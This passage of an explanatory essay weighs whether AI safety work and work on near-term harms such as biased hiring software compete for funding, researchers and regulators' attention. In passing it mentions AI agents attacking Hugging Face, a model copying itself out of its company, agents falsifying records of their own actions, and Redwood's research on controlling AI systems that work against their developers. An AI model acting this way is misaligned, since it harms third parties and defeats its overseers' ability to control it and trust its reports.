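But both causes could grow because the fortune that funded them was growing. Good Ventures' assets had risen by roughly half since the end of 2023, and it expected further growth. In 2023, when Good Ventures' assets had fallen, Coefficient Giving raised its health bar from around 1,000x to about 2,100x, and the $80 vaccination programme would no longer have qualified. It gave three reasons: the fall in assets, changes in how it divided money among causes, and its discovery of more cost-effective programmes. The second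 reason is direct evidence that causes can compete for one funder's money, although the announcement does not identify which causes gained.

The $1 billion is also a one-time increase, and global health funding does not address harms from AI. A donor can give generously to malaria treatment and AI safety research without being interested in helping people whom software has wrongly rejected for a job.

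GiveWell's fundraising shows how hard it is for a recipient to recognise crowding out. In April 2023, GiveWell expected to raise about $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient Giving, but it raised $307 million. Those donors might have switched to AI safety, or GiveWell might have been too optimistic.

### Do charitable appeals take from one another?

Economists have better evidence about ordinary donors, because natural disasters suddenly create a new reason to give. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied American tax records from 2002 to 2017, when there were 327 deadly tornadoes. Among people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, total donations rose by about $2.2 million for each person the tornado killed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above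 zero to about $4.3 million, but a rise in total giving means that the money given in response to tornadoes did not all come from other causes.

Deryugina and Marx also found no loss of income for charities in the areas where these donors lived. But the tax records did not show which charity each donor chose, and the researchers could not test whether charities in other states lost income.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) used daily records of donations by more than 100,000 donors in Britain to 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. It examined six national appeals after disasters abroad. In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to the disaster charities rose to nearly five times their usual level. Donations to all other charities also rose, by 10 percent, but then fell below normal. Over 20 weeks, the other charities received about as much as usual, and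 total giving was almost 7 percent higher. If the disaster charities' gain had come entirely from the others, the others would have lost about 4.5 percent, which the data rule out.

Health charities did lose about 5 percent over the 20 weeks, so one cause can lose funding even when the average change across thousands of charities is zero. Work on near-term AI harms could lose funding in the same way.

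Political donations may be an even closer comparison, since much of the work on AI harms consists of campaigning for new rules. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. But some of the missing political donations might have arrived after those six weeks. Scharf and colleagues would have concluded that disaster appeals help other charities if they had stopped counting after five weeks.

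Laboratory experiments more often find that one charity gains at another's expense, and a 2019 review that Deryugina and Marx quote calls the overall evidence "decidedly mixed". The laboratory results may be a better guide to AI funding than donations after tornadoes are. A household that hears about a tornado can give more by cancelling a weekend away. A foundation with a fixed annual budget is more like a volunteer dividing $10 between two charities in an experiment, because it can give more to one cause only by giving less to others. Tornado appeals also end after a few weeks, whereas AI safety organisations ask for money every year.

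### Reliability that customers pay for

Companies pay for some robustness work because reliable products sell. An airline will pay more for a booking agent that rarely fails, and more still for one that needs no supervision. If a donor pays for research that the agent's developer would have done anyway, the developer can spend its own money on something else, and the donation may add no robustness.

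Customers have much less reason to pay when a failure would hurt someone else. Take a company worth $1 billion whose agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year. On purely financial grounds, it should spend no more than that to remove the danger, which is a thousandth of what removing the danger would be worth to society.

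Roytburg and Miller argue that profits depend more directly on what a system can do than on its restraint. Reliability at a paid task is part of what a system can do. Restraint includes refusing a dangerous request, or stopping when the only way to finish a task is to break into another company's computers. A customer may want both, but restraint is harder to sell if it mostly benefits other people.

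Several kinds of robustness work therefore have no obvious buyer:

- tests for disasters too rare to appear in normal use;
- ways to catch an agent that falsifies records of its own actions;
- basic research that competitors could copy for free;
- safety training in languages whose speakers bring in little revenue.

Near-term harms have the same problem. The employer buys the hiring software, and an applicant whom it wrongly rejects isn't the vendor's customer. So donors should avoid paying for the robustness work that companies will fund themselves, but companies' spending on reliability isn't a reason to leave the rest to the market and give everything to hiring audits.

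Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, depends on donors. Berger told Smith that such organisations "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, since Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 and plans to give it more than $70 million over the next two years. But when OpenAI needed outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it brought in Redwood and METR. OpenAI could have paid someone to investigate, but people would have had less reason to trust investigators who depended on its fees.

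### Two groups of authors

Organisations like Redwood also need people, and the two causes might compete for them even if they never compete for money. The largest study of how the two causes' researchers work together is by Roytburg and Miller, who proposed the joint benchmark for safety and fairness. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model discard papers that were not really about either subject, which left 6,442.

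They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, and one with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. Anything in between counts as mixed, even a paper with nine safety keywords and one ethics keyword. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

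| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one community. This seems to conflict with the table, where half of those authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller probably either left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. All three figures fit if, out of every 1,000 collaborations, 469 are within safety, 362 are within ethics and 169 are between the two, which leaves none for mixed authors.

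The separation is still real. If the people in those 1,000 collaborations had paired up at random, only about 51 percent of the pairs would have been within one community. But "over 80 percent" makes the field sound divided into two camps, when many of the people in it have published on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also write that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5 percent of authors accounted for 88.1 percent of such chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. The concentration therefore has little to do with the divide and arises almost entirely because a few people have very many co-authors. The distances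 are more informative, since only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

The study leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, and people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

The separation between the two fields doesn't show that they compete, either. If safety and ethics researchers have very different skills, a safety laboratory will find it hard to recruit ethics researchers even with high salaries. The mixed authors could move more easily, and so could students who have not yet specialised. To find out whether safety draws people away from fairness, researchers would have to follow these two groups for several years and see whether fewer of them choose fairness when safety jobs become more plentiful or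 better paid.

### When people are scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is the time its own staff have to find and check projects. It also writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another million dollars for safety may achieve little until somebody is free to use it, and spending that million on hiring audits instead would take little away from safety.

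A shortage of staff can still put smaller causes at a disadvantage. Checking a $500,000 proposal may take a grantmaker nearly as long as checking one for $20 million, so a funder in a hurry will prefer the larger one. Coefficient Giving has moved towards bigger grants and faster decisions. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from this year, and it approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

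It also prefers causes in which another organization can vet the grants. One reason it gave for choosing GiveWell was that an outside partner can distribute a large sum with little extra work for the funder's own staff. GiveWell had more than doubled its research team in two years, from 38 people to 79, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Groups that audit hiring software would be easier to fund on that scale if a similar organization vetted them and distributed the money.

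The two causes could also compete for people through pay. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to attract the best candidates. Its main rivals for staff are probably AI companies, whose employees it is urging to leave and start safety projects, but audit teams need some of the same engineers. In a hypothetical example, a $500,000 grant would pay for two engineers for a year at $250,000 each, but only one if salaries rose to $400,000. The auditors would then get less done even though no donor had cut their funding. The size of the effect would depend on how many engineers would consider both jobs.

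Public bodies and donors have the same trouble keeping people. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes struggle to retain staff. The OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants.

Some community groups seem to lack money more than people. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that nearly 3,000 organisations answered its open call. In the first round, 208 of them, or about 7 percent, shared $40.5 million. Applying takes little effort, so some of the other applicants may not have had good plans. Many of the groups in this programme also want to use AI rather than protect people from it. One recipient, for example, helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. But if safety work mostly lacks people while groups like these mostly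 lack money, a donor could fund them without making safety's main shortage worse.

The supply of people is not fixed either. Training programmes can increase it, although a new student may need several years to become a good researcher. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving similarly doubts that global health will have enough concrete plans and capable leaders to use the funding expected. Donors who want both causes to grow therefore have to fund training and new organisations in advance.

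### Fortunes made from AI

Much of the new money may come from AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the sales would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the donors gave away 10 percent a year, that would be around $40 billion, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation spends. Smith expects much of the money to pass through Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation.

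Donors can't count on forty billion dollars a year. That sum could pay for everything in this section many times over, so if it arrived, it would be hard to argue that safety and hiring audits have to compete. Coefficient Giving explains that the money for global health depends on three uncertain things: how much the assets will be worth, what share of them the owners will give away soon, and what share of that will go to health. These multiply, so if each turned out half as large as expected, health would get an eighth of the expected sum. Funding for hiring audits is uncertain in the same way.

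A fall in AI shares would also hit many causes at once. Organisations that had hired staff during the boom would all be looking for new donors in the same year, when donors had less to give. Competition that is hard to see while budgets are growing could then become severe, as Coefficient Giving's higher bar for grants in 2023 suggests.

Donors with AI fortunes may also prefer some kinds of work to others. They can fund research on controlling agents without lowering the value of their AI shares, and the research may even raise it. But they would lose money if a campaign succeeded in making AI companies compensate displaced workers, or in slowing AI development, which safety advocates might want. Dependence on AI wealth could therefore distort both causes, though it would probably distort work on near-term harms more, because so many of the proposals there would cost companies money directly.

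It is harder to say whether donors behave this way. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation", and Coefficient Giving's largest donors made their fortune from Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to pay for independent tests of AI models and for work on jobs, and either could produce results that embarrass OpenAI.

Humanity AI relies much less on AI companies, since members such as Ford and Mellon have older fortunes. It can more easily pay for work those companies dislike, and its early grants to AI Now and Hanna's institute suggest that it will. It is not fully independent, because foundations that invest in the stock market also gain when technology shares rise. It also has far less to spend. Its $500,000 grant to AI Now is less than a third of one percent of what Coefficient Giving gave Resolution.

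## Must laws and public bodies choose between them?

A foundation can pay for an audit of hiring software, but only a law can make an employer hand over the records the auditors need. Regulators and legislators have limited time and staff, so they might drop one cause to pursue the other. Three official decisions, one in Britain and two in the European Union, look like examples of this. In each, a public body dropped, demoted or postponed work on discrimination while work on catastrophic risks went ahead, though each decision also has other possible causes.

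### A British institute gives up bias

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work to check that organisations adopt AI safely.

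Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with what Rishi Sunak said when he set up the institute as prime minister in 2023. According to The Independent, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" by the change (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

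So a public body did drop one subject and keep the other. But Kyle never argued that testing for weapons left no staff to test for bias, and politics is a better explanation. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 wanted AI to produce economic growth, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day of the renaming. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle also dropped freedom of speech, and people who worry about extinction have no particular objection to free speech. But both bias and free speech are politically contentious, especially with the Trump administration.

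The change still had a drawback, because the institute's scientists can examine powerful models before their release and the winners of a grant competition usually can't. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was also small. The government launched it in October 2023 with up to £400,000, while the taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million. That imbalance already existed when Sunak was promising to cover both subjects, and the renaming made it official.

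### How discrimination slid down a European list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Companies that make the most capable models must assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks". The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from nearly 1,000 participants. Their choice of which risks to list mattered a great deal, because signatories must always test for those risks.

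| Version of the code | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six risks that companies must treat as systemic |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Accounts differ |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks |
| Final version, July 2025 | An example to consider, but not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess |

The European Commission published the first draft, which listed "large-scale illegal discrimination" alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, still complained that the draft favoured "theoretical safety risks" over documented violations of rights (CDT, 2024).

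Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date the demotion to the second draft. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), two of whom were members of the working group, date it to the third in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters said they looked for harms that can spread faster than anyone can respond, that are hard to reverse and that a small number of people can cause. An engineered plague fits that description much better than a biased model does.

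The four compulsory risks in the final version are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider discrimination when they list further risks, but it counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. In practice, the final version still ranks risks, because it makes four compulsory and lists others as examples. Torchio and Goodger praise it for no longer ranking systemic risks, but they also want the Commission to add discrimination at the next review.

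The drafters' stated reason was that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, deal with rights better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this. Most of the Act's protections against discrimination bind the company that sells a hiring system, which may be unable to fix bias in the underlying model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users. CDT also argues that discrimination is related to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

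Critics suspect a simpler reason. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that one workshop participant spoke of easing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Torchio and Goodger report that AI companies had privileged access to the Commission and that American officials tried to influence the text.

If pressure from safety advocates had pushed discrimination out of the text, we would expect the safety rules to have grown stronger. Some did, but others got weaker. The drafters removed binding protection for whistleblowers, and the final text mentions such protection only as one sign of a healthy company culture. Companies also don't have to give regulators a full report on a model until the model is released, so a regulator might learn of a dangerous capability too late. Industry pressure explains both the weaker safety rules and the removal of discrimination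 from the text.

It doesn't explain why discrimination lost more. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) suggests a reason. Defenders of the third draft argued that companies could comply easily because the draft resembled safety frameworks that many were "already using". But those frameworks were mostly about catastrophic risks, and many omitted bias. The drafters could therefore require tests for weapons without giving companies much extra work, whereas tests for discrimination would have been a new burden. If so, earlier attention to catastrophic risks put discrimination at a disadvantage, though not because anyone in Brussels had to choose between them.

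### Sixteen more months for hiring software

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Its main duties for makers and users of these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned, so the companies behind the largest models got no extra time.

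The official reason for the delay is that businesses needed technical standards to tell them how to comply, and the standards were late (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). This is plausible, because two private European bodies are still writing the standards for high-risk systems, and the Commission expected them to take up to three years. The makers of general-purpose models could already use the code of practice, which was a year old. The EU also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Far more companies sell or use high-risk systems than build the largest models, so delaying the rules for high-risk systems had more supporters. These reasons could explain the delay even if nobody preferred preventing extinction to preventing discrimination.

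Two details make competition between the causes an even weaker explanation. The postponed duties include requirements for accuracy and robustness, so those were delayed by 16 months too. The Omnibus also strengthens some protections against present harms. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). It also gives companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Checking whether software treats ethnic groups differently requires data on people's ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the use of that data.

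The two European decisions did more damage together than either did alone. The code's drafters left discrimination largely to other laws, especially the rules on high-risk systems, and a year later the EU postponed those rules. Older equality and data protection laws still apply, but until December 2027 a job applicant in Paris lacks much of the protection the drafters relied on.

### Laws that rise and fall together

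In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI addressed both causes. It required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on the most powerful models, and it directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, so competition between the causes cannot explain the loss of either part.

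California has adopted rules on both AI safety and near-term harms. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Two days later, state regulations against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect. In September 2026 the state added laws on AI auditing and on firing decisions made by AI alone.

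California might still have passed more laws on hiring without SB 53. But a legislature that handles hundreds of bills a year probably has room for more than one about AI, and the state's civil rights agency, not the legislature, wrote the hiring regulations.

In these few cases, a government's general attitude to regulating AI companies seems to matter more than which danger it fears most. Advocates for either cause have reason to worry when the other cause loses in a legislature, because the same opponents may oppose them next.

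### Shared causes and shared rules

Tokson and colleagues argue that law should cover every major stage of an AI system's life: design, training, deployment and later modification. A government that examined models for present harms before release might also catch dangerous models. Once such a law exists, amending it to deal with new threats is easier than writing a new one. Fear of catastrophe can also help address present harms, by winning support from politicians who have never cared much about discrimination or privacy.

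The EU added the ban on intimate images to an existing law, which supports the point about amendments. But the same amending law postponed the rules on hiring software. A comprehensive law is easier to extend than to create, but it is also easy to weaken. Biden's order shows the danger of putting everything in one measure.

Brauner and Chan's deeper reason for expecting shared rules to work is that they think both kinds of harm have the same root causes, unreliable design and competitive pressure. They compare the situation to climate change, where governments must deal with today's disasters while preventing worse ones. The comparison is fair, but a remedy can address a shared cause and still miss one of the harms. For example, Brauner and Chan suggest that governments monitor who is using large amounts of computing power. This could reveal that a company is secretly training a very powerful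 model, but it would not detect a biased program that ranks job applications on an ordinary office server.

Audits, incident reports and liability are more promising, because each can serve both causes for at least part of the way.

### Audits

An audit has roughly four steps:

1. Somebody decides which risks the auditors will examine.
2. The auditors get access to the system and its records.
3. They test it.
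4. They report to somebody who can demand changes.

Both of the foundation's original applicants need the second and fourth steps. If the teams have no right of access, a company can refuse to let them in, and without enforcement it can ignore what they find. One law can cover access, enforcement, the auditors' independence and their duty to keep trade secrets. Some tests also serve both causes. Tokson and colleagues point out that *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, can reveal abusive answers as well as how the model acts in unfamiliar situations and how easily people can manipulate it.

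The code treats the two causes differently at the first and third steps. The final EU code, published by the European Commission, requires independent outsiders to evaluate most new models with systemic risk. Evaluators should have suitable access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. But outsiders have little reason to look for discrimination if the company has not identified it as a systemic risk. CDT noted that the third draft did not even require them to check whether the company had left out a risk.

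New York City's audit law has the opposite gap. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an annual bias audit for certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A tool could pass and still go wrong whenever an applicant uses an unusual file format, because the audit doesn't have to test robustness. The law has not worked very well for fairness either. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

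### Incident reports

Under the EU code, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must send regulators a first report by a deadline that depends on the harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 |
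| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 |

The company first describes what happened, who was harmed and what it plans to do. It adds information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to submit a final report with an analysis of the causes. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would belong in the second row and unlawful discrimination in the fourth. One office can receive both reports and may notice that they have a common cause, such as a company's habit of releasing models before it finishes testing them.

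Incident reporting works only if somebody notices the incident. Discrimination, unlike a power cut, may be invisible even to its victims. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and hiring software rejects 800 of the men and 860 of the women. Sixty women have lost out because of their sex, but each of the 860 knows only that she didn't get the job, and there is a 7 percent chance that she is one of the 60. Nobody has an incident to report until someone compares the totals. To reveal discrimination, employers would therefore need to publish selection rates regularly as well as report incidents.

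A report about an irreversible disaster comes too late, so reporting helps prevent catastrophe only when smaller incidents serve as warnings. Some of these warnings are *near misses*, cases in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code asks companies to include patterns in near misses only when these may be connected to a serious incident that did happen, so other near misses can go unreported.

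### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes if a victim sues and shows that the company is responsible. The main benefit is prevention, because a company that expects to lose $3 million in court would rather spend $1 million preventing the harm. Tokson and colleagues, for instance, expect liability for driverless cars to encourage careful testing in new surroundings. A company doesn't need to know whether its system is more likely to fail through bias or brittleness, as long as it will have to pay either way.

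Small and hidden harms escape this pressure. If a woman loses $20,000 in wages because of biased software and a lawsuit would cost her $30,000, she won't sue, even if she can prove her case. Five hundred such women have lost $10 million between them and could afford to sue together, but they first have to find out that the software was biased against them.

Liability also can't fully cover enormous harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after human extinction there would be no courts. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay in advance, through extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage, and a court finds that there was a one in 1,000 chance of its causing $50 billion instead. The court could add $50 million to the damages, which a large company can pay. But judges would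 have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and the parties' experts would disagree wildly.

Liability therefore works best for harms large enough to be worth a lawsuit and small enough for a company to pay for. Unequal treatment sometimes falls in that range, but unequal income hardly ever does. When a firm lawfully replaces its clerks with reliable, unbiased software, an auditor finds nothing wrong, there is no incident to report and the clerks have nobody to sue. The same is true when a country loses its call centres. A law on AI safety is a poor substitute for the taxes, benefits and trade agreements needed to reduce these two kinds of inequality.

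### Agreeing on the rule and not the reason

People can support a joint audit law for different reasons. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that people concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks use what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an *incompletely theorised agreement*. In such an agreement, people support the same practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. The hiring auditors could support a right of access because they care about discrimination, and the agent testers because they fear a catastrophe.

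People can support the proposal without sharing a philosophy, and California's experience suggests that both sides' measures can pass. But people's different reasons for supporting a law matter again when somebody has to carry it out. Most people who wanted the EU to control "systemic risk" could agree on the phrase, but they disagreed when the drafters had to decide which risks it covered. Supporters of an agreement about access would have the same problem as soon as the auditing office had requests for 50 audits and money for 20. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing both kinds of test into the law, or by reserving part of the auditors' budget for each, while they still have everybody's support.

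### Rules that only large companies can afford

Some conflicts remain even when everyone cooperates. Safety rules can increase inequality if they cost companies the same amount regardless of size. Suppose testing and paperwork cost any company that builds advanced models $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, and 25 percent for one with $20 million. The small company may give up or sell itself to the large one, which can then charge higher prices and send more of the gains to its shareholders.

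The best evidence comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising. AI is a different market, and websites may have kept Google because they trusted it to comply rather than because small suppliers couldn't afford to. Still, the regulation protects people's rights and has nothing to do with extinction, so rules against near-term harms can evidently favour large companies too.

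AI rules usually exempt small companies or require less of them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which few small companies can afford. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the EU code, a small company may put one manager in charge of overseeing risk, while a large one needs a committee or an independent body. A small company can also ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

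But a model isn't safer just because its developer has little money. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rivalled leading models in early 2025. Judging by the company's statements, R1's training fell below the EU threshold. The AI Office could still have designated it as a systemic risk, so a threshold need not fully exempt the models below it if regulators can override it. Regulators then need enough staff to notice which small companies' models are dangerous.

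Governments could also keep the same tests for everyone and pay for small companies' tests, or run a public laboratory that tests models for free. Either option would cost taxpayers money but avoid both the exemption and most of the pressure on small companies. The second draft of the EU code suggested a cheaper version, in which companies would be encouraged to share tests and equipment.

### Who pays for waiting?

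The other conflict comes from delay. If a safety law holds back a useful system for a year, people who would have benefited go without it, and those with the fewest alternatives may lose most. For a medical system, these would be patients who can't see a specialist while they wait, as a patient in Boston can.

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied an AI assistant for clinicians. Over 39,849 patient visits, clinicians who had the assistant made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and patients' reports of their recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. But if the improvement is real, withholding such a tool harms some patients.

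Whether a delay causes too many deaths depends on how much it lowers the risk of human extinction. Suppose a one-year delay causes 50,000 deaths in poor countries. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 160,000. If it causes 5 million deaths, the reduction has to be more than one in 1,600. Bostrom, who also counts future generations, calculated in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

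These sums assume that waiting reduces the risk, which it might not. If only careful companies wait, careless ones may overtake them. The sums also leave out how the benefits and harms would be distributed. Everyone would share the protection from extinction, but the deaths from delay would fall mainly on poor people, who had little say in the decision. Someone who puts rights first could object to that even if the totals favoured waiting.

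Lawmakers can avoid much of the conflict if they are careful about what they delay. The assistant in Nairobi used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A law that slowed the training of more powerful models would not have taken it away, although it might have postponed a better successor. Patients would feel the effects sooner if every clinic's software had to pass a long approval process, and rules of that kind are mostly meant to prevent near-term harms. There is a reason for such rules, since an assistant that nobody has tested in Swahili might give dangerous advice. To protect these patients, a government could test the assistant quickly in their languages and save the longest delays for models whose failure could harm people far beyond the clinic.
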